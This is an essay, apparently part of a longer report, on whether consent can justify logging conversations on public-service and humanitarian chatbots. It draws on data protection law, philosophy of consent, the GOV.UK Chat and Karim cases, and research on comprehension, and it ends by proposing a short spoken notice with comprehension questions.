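The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has much the same six bases. Under Recital 43, part of its explanatory preamble, an organisation should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance between it and the person, particularly if it is a public authority. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers other bases more appropriate for public authorities in principle, but does not exclude consent altogether.

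The Board gives the example of a town that offers residents email updates about delays from planned roadworks. Residents can refuse freely because they lose no core service, and the town also puts the information on its website. The Board adds that an organisation offering a second version of a service without the extra data use must provide both versions itself, and they must be genuinely equivalent. An agency therefore could not defend its chatbot by pointing to a charity that answers similar questions.

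A public authority usually relies on public task instead of consent, and that task must have a basis in law. It can't rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks. People can object to processing under public task, and European law gives them a stronger right to do so than the ICRC does. If a person objects on grounds relating to her own situation, the authority must stop processing her data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for a legal claim.

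Health data need a justification beyond the legal basis, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits their use unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but that consent is not valid if the woman could not freely refuse. Another covers health care under the responsibility of someone bound by professional secrecy, which suits a nurse checking for danger signs much better than a contractor who reads messages to improve the chatbot's wording. The exception for vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it will rarely cover a woman who is able to message the chatbot.

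India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unconditional. In one of the Act's examples, a telemedicine app asks for a patient's phone contacts. Her consent to share them has no effect, because the app does not need them to provide the service. But the Act also lets the state use personal data without fresh consent to provide subsidies, benefits and services. In another example, a pregnant woman signs up for maternity benefits and consents to the use of her data for that purpose. The government may then also use her data to check whether she qualifies for other benefits.

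India's Rules, issued in November 2025, set standards for the state's use of its power to process data without consent. Officials may use only the data they need, must delete them when the purpose no longer requires them, and must give people a contact for questions. The main duties start in May 2027, 18 months after the Rules were issued. The Act has no general right to object and no separate category for health data, so if a government line logs Indian women's messages without consent, they get less protection than the ICRC would give them. It is also unclear whether reading the logs to check a chatbot counts as providing a benefit. A charity that runs its own line could not use the state's power.

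### GOV.UK Chat and the freedom to go elsewhere

The British government has used both approaches. The Department for Business and Trade's *Privacy notice for testing of the AI assistant*, which covers a chatbot for exporters, gives public task as the legal basis, founded on the Trade Act 1974. The department keeps transcripts for 90 days, and testers can object. The Government Digital Service relied on users' consent for GOV.UK Chat, according to its privacy notice of October 2025. For people whose details appear on the government pages the chatbot searches, it relied on public task, although the notice mistakenly cited the paragraph on legitimate interests.

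That notice covered only people testing the chatbot on iPhones. The Government Digital Service has since extended it to app users in general. *Self-employed*, an article published after the launch by the trade site Freelance Informer, quotes the reworded notice and reports that the sign-in code and the 12-month storage period remain. In August 2026, the Government Digital Service described its last introductory screen as "framing consent", so consent is probably still the basis.

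Oddly, the Government Digital Service (GDS) terms and conditions have a user agree not to enter personal data, while the privacy notice asks her to consent to the processing of whatever she enters. Under the terms, she also "acknowledges" the collection of data by using the chatbot, which is weaker than agreeing to it. The October notice named no Article 9 exception for health details in users' questions. GDS can reply that it tells people to leave such details out, but its own design article shows someone typing, "I have just had a baby, how can the government help me?" That is a natural question, and it is arguably health data once a code links it to a person.

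Whether people can refuse freely matters more. They can use the app while declining its analytics, according to GDS's *GOV.UK app privacy notice*. They can't use the chatbot without having their conversations logged, so anyone who objects has to get answers another way.

The website is a good alternative for most people. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), presents the chatbot as an "additional choice". When a reader asked about people without smartphones, GDS replied that the website's information is always available in a browser. The chatbot's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that testers found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing the site but comparable to the site's search. Most people would therefore lose little by refusing. The website also collects less data about them. According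 to its *Privacy notice*, the site uses Google Analytics only with consent, though some processing for site security doesn't depend on consent.

The phone lines are a less convincing alternative. Freelance Informer reports that they will stay open for complex cases, but that the tax authority's call centres can receive up to 100,000 calls a day. People who write to GOV.UK instead are still recorded. According to GDS's *User support privacy notice*, their messages are stored in Zendesk on the basis of public task.

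For a confident reader with a browser, consent to GOV.UK Chat's logging is about as free as consent to the town's roadworks emails. It is less free for someone who cannot find what she needs in 80,000 pages of guidance, because search does not let her ask a follow-up question. It could also become less free for everyone. GDS plans to add features, and Trendall reports that the government hopes the chatbot will relieve pressure on its existing channels. If a helpline closes, or the chatbot starts doing things that the website cannot, people who refuse will give up more, even if the privacy notice stays the same. GDS should therefore review its legal basis for logging whenever either happens.

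### Choices without an acceptable alternative

The rules so far assume that people cannot give valid consent if they have no acceptable alternative. Philosophers disagree about this, and surgery is the standard counterexample. A patient who will die unless her gangrenous leg is amputated has no acceptable alternative, yet her consent plainly matters, because it makes the operation a treatment rather than an assault.

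In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues that someone coerces you if his proposal is wrongful and you have no reasonable choice but to accept it. The surgeon's proposal is not wrongful, because he did not cause the gangrene and is offering to make the patient better off than she would be without him. A robber's proposal is wrongful because his victim was already entitled to keep her wallet. Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat therefore depends on what the person receiving it was already owed.

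The 20,000 users of the invented line who have no other way to reach it meet the condition about choice. Whether they meet the other condition for coercion depends on who runs the line. If a government has a duty to tell women about their benefits, then refusing to answer unless they accept logging is a threat to withhold something it owes them. A charity that sets the same terms but has no duty to run a chatbot is making an offer, so a woman who sees the same screen could be coerced by the government but not by the charity.

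In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti defines a choice as non-voluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. She imagines a woman who lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops the woman from leaving, but she would die if she did, so she does not stay voluntarily. Another woman lives in a city whose fence she cannot cross, but she loves the place and would stay anyway, so she stays voluntarily even though she is not free to leave.

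On this view, some of the 20,000 do consent voluntarily, because they would have agreed even if refusing had no downside. But the agency can't tell who they are. If 16,000 would have agreed anyway and 4,000 would have refused, all 20,000 still tap the same button.

Olsaretti's definition also makes the amputation non-voluntary, so anyone who accepts it must explain why the surgeon may operate. The natural answer is that the operation is for the patient's benefit and that she wants it, given the state of her leg. Logging is different because most of its benefits go to later users and the agency.

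A third position is that the consent is valid but something is still wrong. In *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019), Joseph Millum and Michael Garnett distinguish coercion that invalidates consent from coercion as subjection, which means being under someone else's will in a way that sets back your interests. They argue that offers of payment seldom invalidate consent but sometimes subject people in this way. A poor woman's consent to logging could likewise be valid while the agency's power over her is still a harm that the agency ought to reduce.

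An agency can choose a legal basis without settling this dispute. If Olsaretti is right that valid consent must be voluntary, the agency cannot rely on consent from people who have nowhere else to go. If Wertheimer is right, an agency relying on consent must first show that it does not owe women an unlogged answer, presumably because it cannot run the service safely without some logs. But if it can show that, it already has most of the case for using public task as its legal basis, and the woman's tap on "I agree" adds little.

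Pressure can also come from people at home. Millum argued in *Consent Under Pressure* (2014) that a serious and illegitimate threat can invalidate consent even if it comes from a third party rather than the person asking for consent. The ICRC considers the reverse case, in which others pressure someone to withdraw consent. If her vital interests are at stake, the organisation may be able to rely on those interests as its basis for continuing to use her data.

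### Critics of consent and their critics

Even freely given consent may cover less than it seems to. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that people consent to an action under a particular description. A woman may agree to let the agency "use messages to improve the service" without agreeing to let a contractor read about her marriage, even though this reading is part of the improvement. A longer notice would help somewhat, but no notice can include every description that might matter to her.

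O'Neill therefore gives consent a more modest purpose, to assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. For that, they need to control how much information they receive and be able to withdraw their consent. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), she and Neil Manson describe consent as a waiver of duties that others already owe. An agency with a duty of confidentiality may need a user's waiver before it shows her messages to a researcher, but that waiver does not release the agency from its duty to store them securely.

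Daniel Solove, an American privacy lawyer, adds practical objections in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). Few people read privacy notices, and those who do are poor at weighing an immediate benefit against a vague future risk. Even a perfect reader would have too many organisations to keep track of and couldn't foresee what her data will reveal once someone combines them. A woman using the invented line might mention her due date in March, her clinic in April and her husband's employer in June. Each fact reveals little about who she is, but together they could identify her, and she consented before she had written any of them.

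Giving up on consent risks paternalism, as Solove himself recognises. If officials decide which logs are acceptable, they override people who would have refused, as well as people who would gladly have shared more. It also risks unchecked collection. The ICRC's list of legitimate interests includes making an organisation's work "more effective and efficient", which could justify almost any log if nobody enforces the ICRC's separate requirement that the data be truly necessary. The Engine Room's *Unpacking informed consent* describes consent as an attempt to protect the less powerful side. It cites research by Dragana Kaurin, who found that organisations collecting refugees' data rarely sought consent, so over-reliance on consent was hardly the problem in that case.

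Solove later proposed, in *Murky Consent* (2024), that organisations should still ask for consent but that it should justify less. He thinks the law should treat most privacy consent as partly fictional, and should require organisations that obtain it to be loyal to people, respect their reasonable expectations and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risks. This seems right for chatbot logs. Consent also seems to do little to limit collection, since of the two British chatbots, the one that relied on it kept conversations about four times as long as the one that did not.

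### Karim, a chatbot for Syrian refugees

In March 2016, the Silicon Valley start-up X2AI launched a psychotherapy chatbot called Karim for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. It chatted in Arabic by text message or Facebook Messenger. According to *Nonhuman humanitarianism* (Madianou, 2021), the company reportedly piloted it on 60 Syrians, "mostly men and boys", in a country with over a million Syrian refugees.

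Madianou, who studies technology in humanitarian aid, objects that the arrangement was unequal. Karim was a pared-down version of Tess, a chatbot that supplemented human therapists in the United States, but the refugees got Karim without any therapists. Their messages went through outside platforms without a formal agreement to protect them. Meanwhile, the company got articles in the New Yorker and the Guardian. She compares such pilots to scientific experiments in former colonies and wants to shift the debate from ethics to power.

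Meaningful consent would have solved only some of the problems with X2AI's trial of Karim. If all 60 people had been shown a perfect notice in their own dialect, understood it and agreed, they would have known that they were taking part in a trial. But they would still have had no therapist to step in during a crisis, and no agreement to protect their data on Facebook. A refugee who refused would often have had no other therapy available. Under the ICRC's rule, that alone would rule out consent as the legal basis.

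The best defence of the pilot is that a limited chatbot might have been better than nothing. Pozzi and De Proost (2025), in *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations*, cite an estimate of about one psychiatrist per 100,000 people in most low- and middle-income countries. They reply that wider access does not excuse a tool that limits refugees' part in making sense of their own distress. They also mention Koko, a company that provided GPT-3-based emotional support to 4,000 people without asking for their consent. Many felt betrayed when they found out. Asking would have prevented that harm, so consent still matters even where it is not enough.

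Madianou does not say in her article what the 60 people who used Karim agreed to or understood. She interviewed aid workers, donors, developers and others with expertise, but not those users. Co-liberative Computing, summarising her 2025 book *Technocolonialism*, says that organisations often test such tools "without proper consent or oversight" and gives what is evidently the Karim pilot as an example. York (2026), reviewing the book in *Mirca Madianou, Technocolonialism*, reports its description of refugee camps as laboratories with "no meaningful informed consent". Both are accounts of Madianou's argument, so they add no independent evidence about the pilot.

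Better evidence from refugees themselves comes from Mae La, a camp in Thailand where people now buy food by having their faces scanned. Madianou and Hill's *Digital identity, datafication and epidermalisation in a refugee camp* (2025) draws on 174 interviews, as well as group discussions and observation. Most of the people they spoke to said that nobody had explained the systems to them and that they had no chance to opt out. They conclude that consent is meaningless unless people understand the system and can opt out without being worse off. Monash Lens' *Rethinking digital humanitarianism* similarly describes handing over data as a condition of survival for many Rohingya refugees. Someone whose only route to aid is a chatbot is in the same position, even though the data collected is a conversation log rather than a face scan.

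UNHCR reports that it tested a chatbot in Jordan in 2017 and 2018 with funding from Facebook. According to Madianou, the agency withdrew the chatbot after the pilot uncovered legal, data-protection and other problems.

### The 20,000 users with no other channel

If the hypothetical agency makes logging a condition of using its line, the ICRC's rule excludes consent for 20,000 of the 50,000 users. The other 30,000 could go elsewhere, but some may share a phone or be unable to read the notice.

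The agency might try to justify logging by consent for users who have an alternative to the chatbot, and on another basis for everyone else. It would then have to ask each user whether she has an alternative, which would create another sensitive record. This split would also let better-off users refuse logging but deny that choice to the most dependent.

A better option is to let people use the service without agreeing to logging. If a woman can refuse and still get the same answer on the same line, she doesn't need another channel to be free to refuse. Her consent could then be valid, provided she understands what she is being asked to agree to and believes that refusing will not count against her.

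However, relying on consent would still weaken the checks. Suppose that 30% of conversations come from people who do not agree, and reviewers find that 10% of the answers in the remaining conversations are wrong. The true error rate could be anywhere from 7%, if every unseen answer was right, to 37%, if every one was wrong. If the agency instead logs by default and 2% of conversations drop out because people object, the same 10% finding gives a range of 9.8% to 11.8%. The ends of these ranges are extreme cases, but people who do not respond to a consent request may well be those who struggle with the chatbot, and they need the checks most. Few objections would not prove that people approve, since many may not know that they can object.

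The agency should choose a legal basis for each use of the log. It could rely on vital interests under the ICRC's rules to scan for danger signs and have a nurse follow them up as part of providing health care. To review a random sample of answers, it could rely on public task if it is a government body, or legitimate interests if it is a charity. In both cases it should tell users and let them object without giving reasons. An objection should at least keep a woman's messages out of the sample that staff read. If she also wants no danger-sign scanning, the agency should warn her that nobody will notice a dangerous answer.

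The service could reasonably ask for consent to keep full transcripts for complaints, because keeping them mainly benefits the user. She could have hers deleted early if she accepts that a complaint would then be harder to investigate. The service should also ask for consent to use conversations for research and, separately, to train a speech model. Refusing these uses would not affect the answers she gets, so she could consent freely even if she had no other way to reach the service.

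### Choosing between consent, another basis and no log

An agency can decide by taking one use of the log at a time and working through these steps:

1. Write down what happens to a user who refuse​s. If she loses the service, or gets a worse one, consent cannot be the basis for this use.
2. If she loses nothing, ask whether the use would still work if many people refused. If it would, as with most research, ask for consent. This still requires her to understand the request and to be able to change her mind.
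3. If consent is not possible, or refusals would defeat a necessary safety check, look for another basis. The agency must name the law or the part of its mission that it relies on, show that the use is necessary rather than convenient, and find the additional justification for health data where the law requires one. It must also tell users about the logging and offer them a right to object.
4. If no basis fits, or the assessment finds a risk that the agency can't reduce enough, do not log. The chatbot can answer the question and delete the text.
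5. If the chatbot would be too dangerous without the log, do not run it. The agency can offer a human helpline or fixed, pre-checked answers instead.

A named person should be responsible for each decision. The agency should repeat the steps whenever it redoes the impact assessment, it adds a feature, or another way of getting help closes. It should not ask for consent while keeping another legal basis as a fallback. The European Data Protection Board considers it unfair to tell people that the use of their data depends on their consent, then continue using it on a different basis when they withdraw that consent.

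## Explaining the logging and checking that people understand

An agency has to tell people about the logging whatever legal basis it chooses, and a tap on "I agree" does not show whether they understood. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, usually by questioning people who have recently joined a clinical trial. Their results give some idea of how much a notice is likely to achieve.

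### What people understand after consenting

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. They excluded studies that tested ways to improve consent, so their figures describe ordinary practice. The table lists some of these figures next to the closest chatbot equivalents.

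| What participants had to understand | Share who did | Nearest equivalent on a chatbot line |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | Users can stop the logging later |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | Users can refuse |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | Why staff read conversations |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | What could happen if messages leak |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | Who can see the messages |
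| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | Users still get help if they refuse |
| Placebos | 53.3% | None |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | Different users may get different test wordings |

Participants understood randomisation and placebos least, probably because ordinary care has nothing like them. A patient expects her doctor to pick the treatment that seems best for her, so she finds it hard to take in that a computer will pick it at random. Logging may be similarly hard to grasp, because someone who asks a nurse a question wouldn't expect a stranger to read the conversation weeks later.

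About a third of participants did not understand confidentiality, the element closest to logging. The studies varied so much that the average share who understood it could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 76%. The average may also overstate understanding, because participants who had to answer in their own words did worse on several elements than those who chose from a list. While 67% understood the risks, only 55% could name one.

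Understanding of these elements did not improve over 30 years. Tam and colleagues suggest that it may already be as high as it can get, that trials have become harder to explain, that researchers have not tried hard enough, or that the data were too limited to show a gain. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed the evidence again in *The reality of informed consent* (2021) and still found patients' understanding limited.

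The problem occurs in richer and poorer countries alike. In *The quality of informed consent*, Mandava, Pace and colleagues (2012) compared 47 studies from both groups of countries, though the studies' methods differed too much to combine the results. Understanding varied widely in both groups, and participants in both had trouble understanding randomisation and placebos. The clearer difference was that participants in developing countries seemed less likely to say that they could refuse or withdraw, and more likely to worry about the consequences of doing so.

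A person who says they cannot refuse logging may have misunderstood the notice, or may have understood it but not believed it. If they didn't believe it, a clearer explanation will not help, and the agency needs to find out whether people who refuse actually get the same service.

The closest medical parallel to logging is the biobank, which stores samples and personal data for later research. *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review, describes an American study in which a quarter of participants did not recall signing a consent form and 54% could not correctly say whom they had allowed to share their data. In a Swedish biobank, only 32% knew they could withdraw. In *Health care users’ acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials*, a Ugandan study, most people understood the main points right after discussing them, but almost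 half believed staff destroyed their samples immediately after the laboratory test. Chatbot users may well assume that a message is likewise deleted once they have their answer.

### Which remedies work

In *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to improve participants' understanding. According to Tam and colleagues' summary of the evidence, better consent forms and longer discussions improved understanding significantly, but multimedia did not.

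Improving the forms is the easiest remedy. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, describe the usual American research consent form as long, legalistic and written for someone with eleven years of schooling. Later trials summarised in *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions* found that people given a simplified form understood no less than people given a traditional one, and in one trial they understood more. An agency therefore has little excuse for a long notice, but shortening it may not improve understanding and does not help people who cannot read.

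Longer discussion can help people understand what they are agreeing to. In Haiti, a social worker explained a study in depth to one group of volunteers, using visual props for the key messages. Mantell reports on the science news site SciDev.Net that 80% of the group passed a comprehension test. Daniel Fitzgerald, who led the research, concluded that the standard single meeting might not be enough. An agency with 50,000 users cannot give each one a social worker, so it matters whether a recording can do some of the explaining.

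The best evidence that it can comes from the Gambia, where the main local languages have no standard written form. In *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia*, Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues (2015) randomly divided 311 adults who were about to join a malaria treatment trial. Half watched a 19-minute video in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof, in which members of the trial team acted out what would happen. The other half got the usual procedure, in which a field worker spent about half an hour explaining an English information sheet in the local language. People could then ask questions, which took another 32 minutes on average.

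Everyone answered 26 recorded questions. The median score was 64% in the video group and 40% in the group given the usual talk. The video group still scored higher at each visit over the next four weeks. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that scores would take 67 days to fall to half their starting level after the video and 41 days after the usual talk.

One likely reason the video worked here, when multimedia had done so little elsewhere, is that it was compared with something different. In richer countries, the alternative to a video is a form that most participants can read, but in the Gambia it was a live interpretation whose quality depended on the field worker. The result should still be treated with some caution because the same researchers had developed both the video and the questionnaire. Women also scored lower than men in the trial as a whole, which matters for a maternal-health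 line.

In the focus groups that followed, participants generally saw a signature or thumbprint as a commitment. One said, "When you put your hand in that paper, then you have promised". Most people who had the usual talk thought it morally wrong to leave the trial early, while most who had seen the video said they were free to leave. Some chatbot users may similarly see tapping "agree" as a promise. A few people in the video group would still have preferred to talk to someone, so they could ask about anything unclear.

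The Gambian trial has two practical lessons for an agency. People gradually forget the first explanation, so a woman who joins the invented line early in pregnancy will need reminding well before the birth. Even after 50 minutes of video and questions, people got about a third of the answers wrong, so a 30-second message has to contain far less detail if people are to understand it.

In teach-back, the person repeats the point in her own words, and the explainer corrects any mistake and asks again. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a review, cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared better than the alternatives. It also cites a 2021 survey in which only 17% of hospital doctors in training said they routinely used teach-back when sending patients home.

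People who explain things tend to think they check that others understand. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, but most did so by asking whether there were any questions, and 35% used teach-back. The paper compares this with another researcher's analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, where nobody confirmed understanding in nearly 83% of cases. Asking whether there are any questions is a weak check because people have to understand a good deal to know what they have missed.

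Asking people whether they feel informed is not much better. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, found a gap between what patients thought they understood and what they actually understood. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) found a similar mismatch between perceived and actual control over privacy when they tested an interview chatbot on 188 people. Some could edit their transcript afterwards, some could do so with an AI pointing out identifying details, and some could not edit it at all, yet all three groups reported a similar sense of control.

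Repeated testing also has limits. In an American study of biobank consent by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, participants read either a simplified or a traditional form and took a quiz. Wieten, Blythe and Magnus explain in *Informed Consent* that after each wrong answer, participants reread the relevant part of the form and tried another question on it. A third of the participants still did not understand everything that an expert panel had considered necessary. The panel's list was long, however, and fewer people should fail if an agency tests only two or three facts.

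### Factory workers and financial apps in Lahore

Most of this evidence comes from clinics, where someone is usually there to explain. On a phone, people often have no one to explain the notice. In *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, Pervez, Rahat and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people in this position also have difficulty reading. They looked at predatory financial apps, meaning loan, gambling and trading apps that use misleading screens or needless requests for data to extract money or information. Some lenders use borrowers' contact lists to shame them. One participant said the apps "call your cousins and annoy you".

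The researchers interviewed 34 workers at a factory in Lahore, Pakistan, 24 of them men. All had said they struggled with text-heavy phone screens. The men had a median of eight years of schooling, and the women had a median of zero. The researchers asked each worker to read a real finance app's privacy policy, which was in English. Seventeen could read nothing or only letters, two could read small words, and seven could read the policy without understanding it. Six understood it somewhat, and only two could explain it.

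Most participants (28) did not recall an app ever asking for permission, and seven insisted they had never seen such a request even after looking at a picture of one. Nineteen said they did not know why apps request access to data. Participants may have missed the requests partly because eight of them relied on a relative, a shopkeeper or someone else they trusted to install apps, and that person would have tapped "allow" for them. One worker said "the girl who downloaded things for me" had told her that her data was safe.

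According to the abstract, 85% of participants did not understand basic app permissions, but the results do not show how the researchers arrived at that figure. The closest count is the 28 workers (82%) who could not recall a request, but not remembering a request is different from not understanding it. The researchers attributed some of the "never seen" answers to poor recall.

They also examined 50 apps from the Google Play store and found that 40 (80%) requested more access than their main function required, defined as more than one sensitive permission unrelated to the app's purpose. The sample was broad and included banks, the money-transfer service Wise and a government payment app, so the 80% is not a rate for predatory apps alone.

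For the last part of the study, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model summarised each app's policy in at most 250 simple words. The researchers had the summaries translated into everyday Urdu and turned into speech. Two privacy lawyers checked ten of the summaries, found no invented practices, and asked for small corrections to two. The researchers also used AI to make pictures of worst cases. The picture for location access showed a stranger tracking a home, and the one for camera access showed someone recording private family moments.

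The same 34 workers rated their confidence in installing an app after looking at its store page, again after hearing the summary, and a third time after seeing the pictures.

| Share of workers | At first | After the spoken summary | After the pictures as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 88% confident | 86% cautious | 94% cautious |
| Women | 73% confident | 42% cautious | 92% cautious |

The direction of the change is striking, but some of the percentages cannot be right. The men's first ratings add up to 109%, and 73% of ten women is not a whole number. The study also had no comparison group, so some workers may have become more cautious simply because the researchers kept asking.

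A bigger problem for anyone designing a notice is that the test measured workers' confidence in installing an app. A worker can become frightened of an app without learning what it collects. After the summary, nobody asked the workers which data the app took or who would get it. Pervez and colleagues conclude that the method can improve comprehension, but their experiment only shows that it changed attitudes.

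Pictures meant to alarm people may be reasonable for a loan shark's app, but on a maternal-health line they could stop a woman from reporting that she is bleeding. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the pictures' psychological effects and that such images might put people off legitimate services. The spoken summaries are more promising for a public service, and current language models should write better ones than Gemini 1.5 Flash did. An agency would still have to check the summaries against its practices and then ask listeners what they had learned.

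The workers' preferences support this. When asked how apps should tell them about data, seven suggested a call or helpline and six wanted a short summary in Urdu. One asked for a call because they could not write messages.

### An AI interviewer that women took for granted

Voice can also make it easier to collect sensitive information from people who have not been told everything. Maurya (2026), in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, compared six ways of surveying 315 married women in four rural districts of northern India. Of the women, 38% had no formal schooling and 44% had only primary education. The ten questions began with age and moved on to money, menstruation, contraception and who decides whether the woman will have another child.

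On average, women answered 46% of the questions when a volunteer read them from paper and 51% on a web form. With a plain automated voice, they answered 68% over the web and 74% by phone. The share rose to 83% when an AI voice used respectful greetings, spoke slowly and reminded women that they could skip questions. It was 89% when the voice also used familiar forms of address and murmured "hmm" or "I understand", but the difference between 83% and 89% was not statistically significant.

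Each volunteer used one method with 15 women, and Maurya assigned the methods based on practicality, not at random. Some of the difference may therefore come from the volunteers or the districts. Women who answered more questions did not necessarily answer them more truthfully.

The women gave spoken consent in their preferred language. They were told that their answers would be anonymous and used only for research, and that they could stop at any time. Nobody told them, or the local health workers who had helped choose the voice and its manner of speaking, that the voice belonged to an AI. Maurya's reason was that people with little experience of AI might need training to avoid confusion. The paper acknowledges that this limited informed consent and the women's autonomy, and proposes a follow-up study that compares disclosure with non-disclosure. It also states that the original study had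 no formal approval from an ethics board.

An agency could easily give the same reason for leaving logging out of its notice, and the reason is weak in both cases. To decide whether to discuss contraception with a chatbot, a woman needs to know that it is a machine and who will see what she says. She does not need to know how a language model works, which is the part that would take training to explain. If designers can consult health workers about the right way to say "I understand", they can also ask them how to explain these two things.

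### GOV.UK Chat's three screens

The British government's chatbot tells people that it is an AI. According to the Government Digital Service, the first of its three introductory screens explains the chatbot's purpose and scope, and the second reminds people that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check answers against the linked sources. The last screen frames consent by explaining how conversation data is used.

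This is better than a link to a privacy policy because the explanation comes before the first question, and one message on a screen is easier to take in than a page of them. The designers developed this arrangement through several rounds of user research. They also checked that parts of the chat itself worked with enlarged text and with screen readers, which read a phone's display aloud.

However, by the third screen, people who opened the app to ask about a tax bill are probably impatient to ask their question. The designers report what users thought of the chatbot's abilities, but not how many could say afterwards what happens to their conversations. The government kept a copy of cleared chats, so the designers could have checked users' understanding by adding one question to their usability tests: "If you clear this chat, who still has a copy?"

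Three screens of text would not suit the hypothetical line, because 15,000 of the people who use it cannot read them. The order of the screens could still be useful in a spoken version if the agency moved the part about data to the front.

### How much understanding consent requires

On what philosophers call the standard view, researchers must disclose certain facts, and consent is valid only if the participant understands them. If a third of trial participants do not understand confidentiality and nearly half do not understand randomisation, those participants did not give valid consent on this view.

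The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that the standard view, on which valid consent requires understanding, confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard. He thinks researchers should try to make people understand, but that a person's consent can be valid even if they don't. He also objects that the standard view makes researchers solely responsible for participants' understanding, when participants have a part in it too. Most importantly, it would force researchers to stop many otherwise ethical studies, because patients often mistake research for treatment designed to help them.

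Sreenivasan's argument is strongest when something other than the participant's understanding protects her. If an independent committee has found that a trial offers her more benefit than risk, she loses little by missing some of the details. Few chatbot logs have a safeguard like this. An agency that assesses its own logging, and whose users get little of the benefit, can't rely on his conclusion until it finds an independent reviewer.

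Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, also reject the standard view but set a different requirement for valid consent. They compare two researchers testing a drug, who each tell a volunteer about two risks and warn him that there may be unknown ones. The drug has a third risk, which the first researcher has no way of knowing about and the second knows about but doesn't mention. The volunteer understands the same facts in both cases, yet his consent seems valid only in the first. Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure is meant to prevent one person from controlling another's decision by withholding information.

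On their account, someone asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. But for the consent to be valid, the other person needs to understand only that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what it would permit.

This standard still requires a user to understand that the agency will keep her messages and that its staff may read them, because that is what she is permitting. The agency should also disclose the vendors' names and the exact deletion date, but she can consent without knowing them. If she thinks "agree" means "start the chat", she has not consented to the logging or the review. And if she agrees to let staff check answers, she has not agreed to let a company train a speech model with her messages.

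The account also helps in judging the Indian survey. Maurya knew the interviewer was an AI, and many of the women would presumably have expected someone to tell them. If that fact would have changed a woman's decision, withholding it could invalidate her consent, even though the motive was to avoid confusing her. Millum and Bromwich's account specifically covers information that a researcher withholds out of kindness.

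One worry about their view is that an agency could publish a dense notice, say that it had disclosed everything, and leave users to work out what it means. They reply that a researcher who explains a study in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish has controlled what he learns as surely as if she had said nothing. The same is true if she uses a method that is known to fail when a better one is available. An agency that knows that 30% of its users cannot read likewise controls what those users learn if it sends them only text.

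They add a separate duty to help people decide well, which grows with the stakes, and suggest that researchers should sometimes test understanding because of it. The expert panel in Beskow and Weinfurt's study seems to have agreed that less is required when the stakes are low. Its members had agreed on what a biobank participant must understand, but on several points more than 30% of them were unwilling to turn away someone who did not. The stakes of logging are also low for most users of the invented line, but they are high for the woman who is hiding a benefit claim from her husband, and the agency cannot tell in advance which users are like her.

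Millum and Bromwich's short list seems the right minimum for a chatbot, because a notice can cover it in a few sentences and a few questions can check whether people understand it. The agency should make everything else available to people who want it.

### A spoken notice and three questions

The invented line could play this recording, in the user's own language, before it stores her first conversation:

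> You are talking to a computer, not a person. We keep your messages and phone number for up to 90 days. Our staff may read your messages to check our answers. You can say "no" to this and we will still answer you. If you seem in danger, a nurse may read your message and call you.

The notice has 57 words and takes about 25 seconds to say. It leaves out the messaging company, the software vendors and the label that a filter may attach to a message. A longer recording should cover these for anyone who asks. The agency also has to make sure the notice is true. It planned to keep confirmed failures until it had fixed their cause, which could take longer than 90 days. In those cases, it would need to remove the phone number and rewrite the woman's words. The agency should ask separately, and later, to keep full transcripts for complaints or to use conversations for research.

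If the first message sounds urgent, the line should answer it before playing anything. Otherwise it can ask three questions, which people answer in their own words by voice or text.

| Question | An adequate answer | A sign that she needs another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who might read what you tell us? | People who work for the service | "Nobody", or "only the computer" |
| What happens to your messages after we answer? | The service keeps them for some time | "They disappear" |
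| What happens if you say no to staff checks? | She still gets answers | "You will stop helping me" |

The second question checks for the belief that the Ugandan patients held about their samples. The third checks whether she knows she can refuse, which people in poorer countries were less likely to know in Mandava and colleagues' review. If she gets something wrong, the line should explain that point in different words and ask once more. Software can judge most of the replies, while staff who speak the language check a sample of them. The agency should delete the recordings once it has marked them, so that the test doesn't add to the log.

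The Ugandan researchers noted a lack of guidance on what to do when someone fails to understand, but the answer is fairly clear for a public service. If she gets it wrong twice, the agency should still give her the help she came for and treat her as having refused any use that depends on consent. It could also offer her a call from a person, if a call would be safe for her.

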